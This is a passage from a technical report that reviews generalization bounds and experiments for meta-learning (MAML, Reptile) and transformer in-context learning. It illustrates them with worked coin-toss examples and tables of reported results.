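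Al-Shedivat and colleagues obtain the same contrast between the two methods, with 1/√N for MAML and 1/√N + 1/m for Reptile. But they doubt that support set size is irrelevant for MAML, because the constants in front of 1/√N depend on how smooth the query loss is as a function of U, and a larger support set probably makes it smoother. They suggest that the effects of N and m multiply, so enough tasks can make up for small support sets.

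For the coins this is exactly what happens. The gap under split training was

(2/N)[(1 − α)²V + e(1/m_query + α²/m_support)]

With 1,000 coins, α = 0.5 and five query tosses, the gap is 0.0002 with one support toss and 0.0001 with unlimited support tosses, so it would look flat in an experiment. Over the same range, the new-task loss falls from 0.27 to 0.22.

Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could depend on m even if the bound does not, so they tested whether it does. In one set of experiments, a small network learned sine curves of varying amplitude and frequency. In the other, networks classified photographs from miniImageNet, which has 64 training classes and 20 test classes.

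| What varies | Data | Examples per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, from 10 to 10,000 | Sine curves | 5 support, 1 query | Gap shrinks towards zero |
| N, up to several thousand | miniImageNet | 1 support and 1 query per class | Gap shrinks towards zero |
| Support set, from 2 to 20,000 | Sine curves, N = 1,000 | As varied | Gap stays roughly flat |
| Support set, from 5 to 30 per class | miniImageNet, N = 1,000 | As varied | Gap stays roughly flat |

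They report the gaps as curves, without a table of values. Support examples are still useful, even though the curves are flat. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained MAML on a fixed number of tasks, larger support sets consistently improved its results on new tasks. The same was true of prototypical networks, which assign an image to the class whose average features are nearest.

Chen, Wu and colleagues also compare split training with leave-one-out training, which fits W on m − 1 examples, scores it on the remaining one, and averages over all m choices. Their bound for leave-one-out training contains β again. With 1,000 tasks, the measured gap for leave-one-out training on sine curves is much larger than that for split training at four or five examples, and it falls quickly as m grows. This is partly because the leave-one-out score is computed for a learner with m − 1 examples, while the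 new task has m. For the coins, this difference makes the score too high by α²e/(m(m − 1)), or 0.0026 for m = 5. This part of the gap is harmless because the learner does slightly better on new tasks than its score indicates.

Guan and colleagues show that the rate 1/√N is close to the best possible for independent tasks. They argue that split training is superior to joint training when m is small, because the bound for split training lacks the term that depends on m. This holds for the bound, but a better bound does not guarantee a lower loss on new tasks, as the comparison of MAML and Reptile on coins shows. Chen, Shui and Marchand cite a similar result by Bai and colleagues, who show that joint training can reach a lower excess loss than split training in linear models without label noise.

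The training procedure can also weaken stability. Guan and colleagues prove that for convex losses with kinks, such as the absolute error, training with a constant step size η for T ≥ N steps can give a stability constant of order η√T. With η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, that is about 1, regardless of the number of tasks. In their sine-curve experiments, however, the gap shrank about as well with absolute error as with squared error, so the worst case may be rare.

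### When an old task comes back

Fallah and colleagues study how well MAML does when the next task is drawn at random from the N training tasks, with fresh examples. They assume the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. With m support and m query examples per training task, the average gap is then at most of order 1/(Nm), provided the gradient step for the next task uses only a few examples.

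The proof uses a different definition of stability from Maurer's. Maurer removes a task's whole data set, which can move the best U by an amount of order 1/N. Fallah and colleagues replace only one query example and as many support examples as one gradient step uses. These are a tiny part of the Nm examples in the average loss, and strong convexity keeps the best U from moving by more than order 1/(Nm). Because the tasks are fixed, this product rate is valid, unlike the single-step rates for random new tasks in the previous section.

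In the coin example, the total gap has two parts. If the next coin is one of the N observed coins, the gap is only the noise part of the formula above, (2e/N)(1/m_query + α²/m_support), which is of order 1/(Nm). If the coin is new, the gap grows by 2(1 − α)²V/N. With ten coins, α = 0.5 and five tosses in each set, the noise part is 0.0105 and the new-coin part is 0.002. With 500 tosses in each set, the noise part falls to 0.0001 while the new-coin part stays at 0.002 and makes up nearly all of the remaining gap.

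For a new task, Fallah and colleagues add a term that measures its distance from the old ones. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Coins with μ = 0.5 and μ = 0.9 are 0.4 apart. Write P for the new task's distribution and P_i for that of training task i. If gradients have length at most G and losses are at most M, the term is

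4aG² · (average distance from P to each P_i) + (M + 2aG²) · (distance from P to the average of the P_i)

This term does not require a task environment, and it does not grow with the number of examples in the gradient step, but it can be very loose. Suppose half the training coins have μ = 0.5 and half have μ = 0.9, and the new coin is of either kind. Both distances are 0.2, and with a = 0.25, G = 2 and M = 1 the term is 1.4. With unlimited tosses, the true gap is +0.08 for one kind and −0.08 for the other. (The theorem requires continuous data, but we could satisfy this by printing a random number on every toss.) The term also does not shrink as N grows, because it bounds the gap for each new task separately and does not account for positive and negative gaps cancelling in the average.

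Fallah and colleagues still suggest that a developer who knows future tasks will resemble some training tasks more than others can reduce the distance by giving the similar ones more weight.

Strong convexity rules out neural networks. Without convexity, as they point out, stability arguments need step sizes too small to be practical.

### Noisy gradient steps

The mutual information bounds do not require convexity, but they need a way to limit the information in U. Jose and Simeone do this by adding noise to MAML's outer loop. After each update, the meta-learner adds an independent normal random number with variance v to each of the d weights in U. If the step size is s and the update direction has length at most L, one noisy step can reveal at most (d/2)·ln(1 + s²L²/(dv)) nats about the data used in it. This is the standard limit on how much information a signal can carry through random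 noise. Adding up T steps and using the split-training bound gives

|total gap| ≤ √((σ²Td/N)·ln(1 + s²L²/(dv)))

More noise makes the bound smaller, and enough noise makes it as small as we like. But U then ends up nearly random, so the starting point is of little use.

In their example, the model has three weights and predicts a yes-or-no label from three binary inputs. The meta-learner trains on N = 4 tasks, each with ten support and five query examples, and takes 200 steps of size 0.25. The measured gap falls as the noise rises, as the bound predicts, but the bound is very loose. No gradient of this loss is longer than about 0.51. Even with that value for L, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until the noise reaches a standard deviation of 0.45 per weight. At that level, the noise in each step is typically about six times as long as the longest possible gradient step.

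Chen, Shui and Marchand replace the worst-case length L with gradient incoherence, which is measured during training. It is the difference between the gradient the learner used and the gradient it would have computed from the support data alone. An observer who knows the support sets can predict the second gradient, so only the difference reveals anything about the query sets. The bound adds up the squared length of this difference over all inner and outer steps, weights each step by the ratio of step size to noise, takes the square root and divides by √(N·m_query). The divisor comes from their single-step theorem for split training, but the two-bit example showed that this theorem is false in general.

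### Handwritten characters

Chen, Shui and Marchand tested the bound on Omniglot with noisy MAML. Each task was to tell five characters apart, with 16 images of each character divided between support and query sets. They trained a small convolutional network for 2,000 rounds of 32 tasks each and tested it on 423 new characters. The table shows the range of the measured gap over nine checkpoints, two versions of the bound after 1,800 rounds, and the final accuracy after ten gradient steps. The loss is cross-entropy, which they assume stays below 2.

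| Support / query images per character | Measured gap | Bound from gradient differences | Bound from gradient lengths | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 / 1 | 0.007 to 0.110 | 0.58 | 1.69 | 96.5% |
| 8 / 8 | 0.0002 to 0.041 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 97.1% |
| 1 / 15 | 0.002 to 0.099 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 91.3% |

A third version, with a fixed limit on the gradient, gives values between 14 and 138. Ordinary MAML reaches accuracies of 96.5, 97.1 and 91.1 per cent, almost the same as the noisy version. The noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.000004 per weight at the start of the outer loop.

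The bound from gradient differences is above the measured gap at every checkpoint, but it is small mostly because N is so large. Chen, Shui and Marchand count every possible group of five training characters as a task, which makes N about 2 × 10¹³. The training set has only 1,200 characters with 20 images each, and at most 240 tasks can have no characters in common. With N = 240 and the same gradient differences, the bound would be about 82,000 instead of 0.28. So even if the theorem were true, the experiment would not give a meaningful guarantee for new characters.

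Guan and colleagues tested the effect of dependence between tasks by making half of their sine-curve tasks mirror images of the other half. The gap still shrank as N grew, but more slowly than with independent tasks, and the test error levelled off at a higher value. When tasks depend on each other only in pairs, the main term of their bound is about 1.4 times as large as for independent tasks. Image tasks that reuse the same characters hundreds of times are much less independent than these.

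The accuracies in the table are more informative than the bounds. Moving from eight support images to one lowers accuracy by about six percentage points. The measured gap varies too much between checkpoints to show a clear difference between the splits, and even its largest values are small for a loss that can reach 2. With one support image, MAML does worse mainly because its base learner has too little to learn from, and the query loss already reflects that.

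### Sharing out a fixed number of labels

In *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) trained MAML with a fixed total number of labels, Nm, and varied the number of tasks, N, against the number of labels per task, m. Every task in a run had the same m, split equally between support and query sets. The test tasks did not change.

They first solved a linear regression problem with p inputs, in which each task has its own coefficients. When the budget is large, the best m is proportional to p and does not depend on the budget. For small step sizes a, inputs with variance 1, label noise with standard deviation σ and coefficients whose total spread across tasks is ν, the best size for each half is approximately

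[2(1 + σ²/ν²)]^(1/3) · a^(4/3) · p

With p = 128, σ = ν = 0.2 and a = 0.3, this gives about 41 support and 41 query examples. A developer whose budget doubles should therefore double the number of tasks and keep the size of each task the same.

In the coin example, suppose the budget is 1,000 tosses, α = 0.5, and the new coin always has five support tosses. More coins are then always better, but the difference between two and ten tosses per coin is negligible. The new-task loss is 0.2310 with 500 coins and two tosses each, 0.2311 with 100 coins and ten tosses each, 0.2320 with ten coins and 0.2410 with a single coin.

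Cioba and colleagues found similarly flat curves for images. They used tasks with five classes and tested with five support images per class. On CIFAR-FS, a collection of small photographs, the best allocation was about 20 images per class at small budgets and about 7 at large ones. On miniImageNet it was about 5 at the smallest budget and about 10 at large ones. The curves are noisy, with five runs per allocation, and they flatten as the budget grows. When MAML could draw unlimited new tasks from the same images, its accuracy was about 71 per cent on CIFAR-FS and 63 per cent on miniImageNet.

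Harder tasks needed more images each, and therefore fewer tasks. This held both when 20 per cent of labels were wrong and when all five classes came from the same broad category, such as animals. In a mixture of easy and hard tasks, however, accuracy was slightly higher when the easy ones were given more data. Cioba and colleagues suggest that what the network learns from easy tasks transfers to hard ones.

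The budget in these experiments doesn't quite match what a developer pays for, because tasks draw on a fixed collection of images and the same image can be counted several times. An extra task is usually a new combination of familiar classes, whereas the makers of the photo album would have to find a new person. The results are therefore good evidence against very large training tasks, but weaker evidence about the value of new classes.

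Which gap is larger depends on the training method. Under joint training with many tasks and few examples, the within-task gap should be larger, as it was for the coins. MAML has no within-task gap on new tasks, and its remaining gap was small in the experiments with thousands of tasks. In those experiments, the size of the support set affected accuracy more than it affected the gap. The image experiments did not test the trained learners on new images of the training classes, so they cannot show how much of the remaining error comes from unfamiliar classes.

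## Transformers that learn a new task from examples in the prompt

MAML learns a new task by changing the network's weights, but a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, can learn one with its weights fixed. The user puts a few solved examples and one unsolved example in the prompt, and the network outputs an answer to the unsolved one. Researchers call this in-context learning.

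In the terms of earlier sections, pretraining is the meta-learner, and the weights it produces are U. Reading the prompt is the base learner, which turns m examples into a rule W for answering the next question. The network never stores W separately. N is the number of distinct tasks in pretraining.

Most of the theory uses linear regression as its test case. A task is a vector w of d numbers, and each example is an input x with the label y = w·x + noise. Each pretraining sequence is a list of examples from one task. Many sequences can share the same w, each with fresh examples, so the total number of sequences, n, matters as a third quantity.

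The network predicts each label from the earlier examples before it receives that label. Each example therefore serves first as a query and then as support, so this is a form of split training that does not use up any labels. The within-task gap on a new task is zero, as it was for MAML. Training on every position also seems to help in practice. In a *Transformers as Algorithms* experiment with 6.4 million regression tasks, a transformer trained on all 40 positions learned linear regression, while transformers trained on only ten consecutive positions failed, even at those positions.

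### From recalling old tasks to solving new ones

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) pretrained transformers on a fixed collection of N random task vectors and compared the results with two ideal predictors.

The recalling predictor assumes that the new task is one of the N old ones. It averages the old vectors, weighting each in proportion to exp(−(squared error on the prompt)/(2σ²)), where σ² is the noise variance. This predictor has the lowest possible pretraining loss. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of w, is the best predictor when w is drawn from a normal distribution instead of from the N old vectors.

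Suppose d = 1, the pretraining tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and σ² = 0.25. The new task has w = 0.2, and the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 0.2. The recalling predictor estimates w as 0.66 and ridge regression as 0.16. With more examples, ridge regression approaches the correct value of 0.2, while the recalling predictor moves further from it, towards the nearest pretraining task, w = 1.

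The main experiments used d = 8, up to 16 examples per prompt and 128 million pretraining sequences. With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the recalling predictor, close to optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the recalling predictor's did.

Raventós and colleagues locate a threshold in the number of tasks by training on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra sequences make the transformer more like the recalling predictor if the number of tasks is below the threshold, and more like ridge regression if it is above. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for an eight-layer transformer and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a four-layer one. For a 12-layer transformer, it rose from roughly 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions to 33,000 in 16 and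 66,000 in 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

With 32,768 pretraining tasks, each task appeared in about 3,900 sequences, or some 62,000 examples, far more than in few-shot learning. When the number of pretraining tasks was below the threshold, the transformer therefore struggled with new tasks because it had trained on too few tasks.

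Above the threshold, the transformer solves new tasks nearly optimally, even though the recalling predictor would have a lower pretraining loss. A meta-learner that minimised its objective perfectly would therefore do worse on new tasks. The transformer's success depends on which solution training finds, so a bound that treats every possible output of training alike cannot explain it.

When Raventós and colleagues trained the four-layer transformer four times as long, the threshold stayed the same, so the extra training did not lead to recall above it. Below the threshold, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then moved away. For up to about 1,000 tasks, the training time before this turn grew in proportion to N^0.47. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds a similar sequence in a theoretical model of documents with hidden topics. Above a diversity threshold,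 the in-context solution appears first, and it lasts longer when diversity is higher before a specialised solution replaces it.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds. At the lower one, memorising becomes slow enough that the general solution forms first. At the upper one, the network probably no longer has room to store all the tasks. This would fit the 2023 experiments, in which the larger transformer had a higher threshold. A threshold measured at one model size and training time may therefore not hold at another.

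### Exact losses for linear attention

Transformers combine the items in a prompt through an operation called attention. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) study a single simplified attention layer whose loss they can calculate.

They scale the problem so that w·x has variance 1 and the noise has variance ρ. The layer first summarises the prompt in a vector

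h = (d/m) · (sum of y·x over the m examples)

On average h equals w, and each of its components has noise of variance q = (1 + ρ)d/m. The layer then multiplies h by a matrix that it learned in pretraining, and uses the result as its estimate of w. (We can ignore one extra column of this matrix here.)

If n is unlimited, the best matrix shrinks h by a different factor in each direction. Where the N pretraining vectors have mean square r, the factor is

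r/(r + q) = m/(m + (1 + ρ)d/r)

This has the same form as the best weight for the coin predictor, m/(m + e/V). The layer gives the prompt more weight when the prompt is long or when tasks vary a lot in that direction.

The table uses the formulas of Lu and colleagues with d = 100, ρ = 0.1 and unlimited sequences. The formulas become exact as d, m and N grow together, and simulations at about this size agree with them. The gap here is the environment-level gap, with the test loss on observed tasks as the auxiliary loss.

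| N | m | Loss on fresh prompts from observed tasks | Loss on new tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 0.293 | 0.802 | 0.509 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.411 | 0.520 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.447 | 0.464 | 0.017 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.126 | 0.627 | 0.501 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.152 | 0.153 | 0.0006 |

With 50 tasks, increasing the number of examples tenfold barely changes the gap. Fifty vectors cannot span 100 dimensions, so r is zero in half of all directions, and the layer makes no use of the prompt in those directions. For long prompts, the gap approaches 1 − N/d when N is below d. With more than d tasks, every direction has some variation, so the factor approaches 1 as m grows and the gap eventually shrinks as 1/m². The coin predictor's environment-level gap also shrank at this rate once there were enough tosses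 for U to have little influence. For a fixed ratio of m to d, the gap shrinks as d/N.

With more training tasks, the loss on old tasks rises and the loss on new tasks falls, so the gap between them narrows. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports the same pattern for a learner with fixed features, using 24 to 192 tasks and 1.2 million sequences. For a learner that adapts its features, the gap narrowed mainly because the loss on new tasks fell.

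The number of sequences, n, matters because the matrix has about d² entries. Without regularisation, the loss becomes extremely large when n is close to d² and falls again as n increases further. With long prompts and N below d, a finite n also multiplies the gap by 1 + [ρ/(1 + ρ)]·(md/n). Lu and colleagues print the ratio md/n upside down, which conflicts with their finding that the loss on new tasks diverges when m grows and n stays fixed.

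Lu and colleagues found that in full transformers with d between 20 and 80, the gap closes slightly below N = d. In eight dimensions, this is about 2,000 times fewer tasks than the threshold for the eight-layer transformer of Raventós and colleagues. Lu and colleagues' figure is the number of tasks at which the gap becomes small after a given amount of training, while Raventós and colleagues' is the number at which further training on the same tasks stops encouraging recall. The single layer also can't store thousands of separate vectors, because its matrix can hold only a summary of how they vary.

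*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to new tasks that vary differently from the pretraining tasks, and finds that more diverse pretraining can help or harm. For example, suppose that new tasks use only half of the 100 directions, with the same total variance, and m = 200. With unlimited pretraining tasks, pretraining on just those directions gives a loss of 0.32, and pretraining on all directions gives 0.45. If the new tasks use the other half instead, the layer pretrained on only the first half has a loss of 1.27, worse than the 1.1 from always predicting zero.

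### Dividing the loss instead of the gap

Another line of work asks how much of the loss more data could remove. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, study an ideal Bayesian learner that reads N documents of m words each and predicts every word from all the words before it. Its score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Write ψ for what the documents have in common and θ for what is specific to one document. Then

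average loss = irreducible part + I(all data; ψ)/(Nm) + I(one document; θ | ψ)/m

The irreducible part is the loss that remains when θ is known. The other two parts are the extra loss from having to learn ψ and θ. If ψ and θ take finitely many values, the information terms cannot exceed their entropies.

Suppose that 1,000 models could generate documents, but the corpus uses only two of them. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so learning the pair takes at most 13.1 nats. Learning which of the two wrote a given document takes at most 0.69 nats. With N = 100 documents of m = 10 words each, the meta-learning part of the error is at most 0.013 nats per word and the within-task part is at most 0.069. For a learner that treated each document separately, the error could be up to 0.69 nats per word. Jeon and colleagues explain learning from short prompts in this way. If pretraining has covered the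 possible models, the transformer only has to identify the right one from the prompt.

Unlike a division of the generalisation gap, this division of the error uses no training score that could mislead, because the learner predicts each word before reading it. A predictor that ignores its prompt can have a tiny gap, but the loss it fails to remove still counts as error here.

The factor Nm applies to the average loss over the N pretraining documents, so it does not conflict with the false product rates discussed earlier in the report. For a new prompt of t words, with t at most m, Jeon and colleagues bound the meta-learning part by I(all data; ψ)/(Nt), where t replaces the document length m in the denominator. This holds because each further document adds, on average, no more information about ψ than the one before, so a new document adds at most 1/N of the information provided by the first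 N. In the example, the bound for a ten-word prompt is 0.013 whether the 100 documents each have ten words or ten thousand.

A real transformer's predictions differ from those of an ideal Bayesian learner. For squared error, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the loss beyond the noise into two parts. The posterior variance is the loss that remains even for the ideal predictor, and the Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the trained network's predictions and the ideal predictor's.

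In the linear-attention table, the loss of 0.520 for N = 200 and m = 200 consists of 0.1 from noise, 0.084 from posterior variance and 0.336 from the Bayes gap. Unlimited tasks would remove only 0.066 of the Bayes gap. The remaining 0.270 arises because a single layer of linear attention cannot perform ridge regression.

Wakayama and Suzuki analyse a simplified transformer with f features, trained on N sequences of length m, each with its own task. They bound the Bayes gap by an approximation error plus terms of order f/(Nm) and 1/N, so longer sequences shrink only the f/(Nm) term. They also pretrained a GPT-2-style transformer on varying numbers of sequences of different lengths. A curve with both terms explained 91 per cent of the variation in the Bayes gap, compared with 3 per cent for a curve in N alone and 2 per cent for one in m alone. The comparison favours the joint curve because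 the pooled runs varied both quantities, but it does show that neither quantity is enough to explain the variation alone.

### What unlimited tasks cannot replace

Posterior variance falls only with more examples in the prompt. For a family of smooth functions, *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error that holds for any number of independent pretraining tasks, and even for a learner that knows the task distribution exactly.

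The number of examples a prompt needs depends on how much the tasks have in common. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this with quadratic functions of five inputs, which have 21 coefficients. In one experiment, every task was a mixture of the same two functions, which the transformer had to learn in pretraining. The table shows the mean squared error on new tasks of this kind.

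| Examples in the prompt | Transformer pretrained on the two-function family | Transformer pretrained on all quadratics | Ridge regression with 21 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 0.355 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

Ridge regression needs 20 examples to outperform the first transformer with four. The general transformer doesn't have this advantage, and by 16 examples it performs much worse than ridge regression.

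Shi and colleagues also prove a bound with separate terms for prompt length, m, and the number of tasks, N. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the prompt-length term is of order m^(−1/3), whatever the dimension of the tasks. The term for the number of tasks depends heavily on dimension. For a two-dimensional family with five inputs, it is of order (m²/N)^(2/19) at best, so halving it takes about 700 times as many tasks. Longer prompts increase this term because the network has to handle larger inputs.

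### A bound from stability

*Transformers as Algorithms* applies the idea of stability to the prompt. Its assumption is that replacing one example in a prompt of length m changes the expected loss on the next example by at most K/m. Let C be the logarithm of the number of noticeably different algorithms that the network can represent, which is roughly its number of weights. With one sequence per task, and apart from constants, the excess loss on fresh prompts from the observed tasks is then at most of order

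(1 + K ln m) · √(C/(Nm))

The proof fixes the tasks and reveals their examples one at a time. An early example affects every later prediction, but stability limits the resulting change in the task's average loss to about (1 + K ln m)/m. The Nm small changes mostly cancel, which gives the product rate. As in the section on product rates, this rate is possible because the tasks are fixed.

For new tasks, *Transformers as Algorithms* adds a term of order √(C/N), which more sequences per task do not reduce.

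Both terms are far too large for real networks. The theorem's value of K grows exponentially with the number of layers and exceeds a billion for 12 layers with moderate limits on the attention weights. The eight-layer transformer in the 2023 experiments has roughly 1.6 million weights, so √(C/N) is about 7 for 32,768 tasks, even though that network solves new tasks nearly optimally.

Experiments in the same paper suggest that C is the wrong measure. The transformers learned noiseless regression in d = 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, training on N tasks, with N between d² and 5d², and unlimited sequences from each task. The loss curves for new tasks coincided whenever m/d and N/d² were the same, and a 64-fold increase in the number of weights made little difference. The error from having too few tasks therefore seems to depend on d²/N, not on the size of the network. That is worse than the d/N of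 linear attention, and in principle order d tasks are enough to estimate how the task vectors vary.

### Generating tasks without limit

If a computer can generate tasks, N can be as large as the available computing power allows. TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, is pretrained on tasks generated this way. Each row of a table is an example, and the network predicts one column from the others. During pretraining, a program creates a random set of causal relations between variables, generates a table from them and hides some of the labels. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of synthetic tables at about 130 million. Given a real table, the network takes the labelled rows as a prompt and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights.

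TabPFN is still being developed. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies versions 3 and 3.5 to a chemical problem, which took less computing time than tuning and fitting XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. Rival systems use even more tasks. TabFM, for example, trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

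When every table is new, the network's loss on the next batch before the weight update is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new synthetic tasks, so there is no environment-level gap within the synthetic environment.

Training on more synthetic tasks does not remove the error caused by having too few examples per task. Suppose a program generates coins whose probability of heads, μ, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and real coins have the same distribution. After m tosses, the ideal prediction is (heads + 1)/(m + 2), and its average excess loss is 1/(6(m + 2)). With ten tosses, this is about 0.014, however many synthetic coins the network has seen.

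Real tables may also differ from synthetic ones, an example of the environment shift discussed with the mutual information bounds. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) explains that these networks approximate an average over all the processes the program could have used, weighted by how probable each is given the labelled rows. If the program can generate only coins with μ = 0.3 or 0.7, and a real coin has μ = 0.9, the prediction approaches 0.7 and the excess loss approaches 0.04. Neither more synthetic coins nor more real tosses will reduce it. With the uniform program, the excess loss for the same coin is 0.011 after ten tosses and 0.0009 after 100. A program that generates a wide range of tasks therefore lets the examples in the prompt correct a mismatch, but it requires more examples than a narrower program that fits the real task.

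Developers have therefore focused on the generator. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) mainly studies it, and notes that TabPFN's second version changed both the generator and the network, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the generator. Others add real data. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining on real tables can be competitive, and that further training on them can improve TabPFN's second version.

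Tasks are scarce again when developers use real tables to compare generators of synthetic ones. The TabArena leaderboard, as Seldon's developers present it, covers 38 classification and 13 regression datasets. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 generators by their average loss, between 0 and 1, on these 51 tables, and treats the tables as independent draws from the environment of real ones. We can then be 95 per cent confident, by the calculation for the thousand candidate models in the first section, only that no generator's average loss on the 51 tables is more than 0.31 below its expected loss on new ones. The actual gap is probably much smaller, because similar generators produce similar networks, but generating more synthetic tables would not reduce it.
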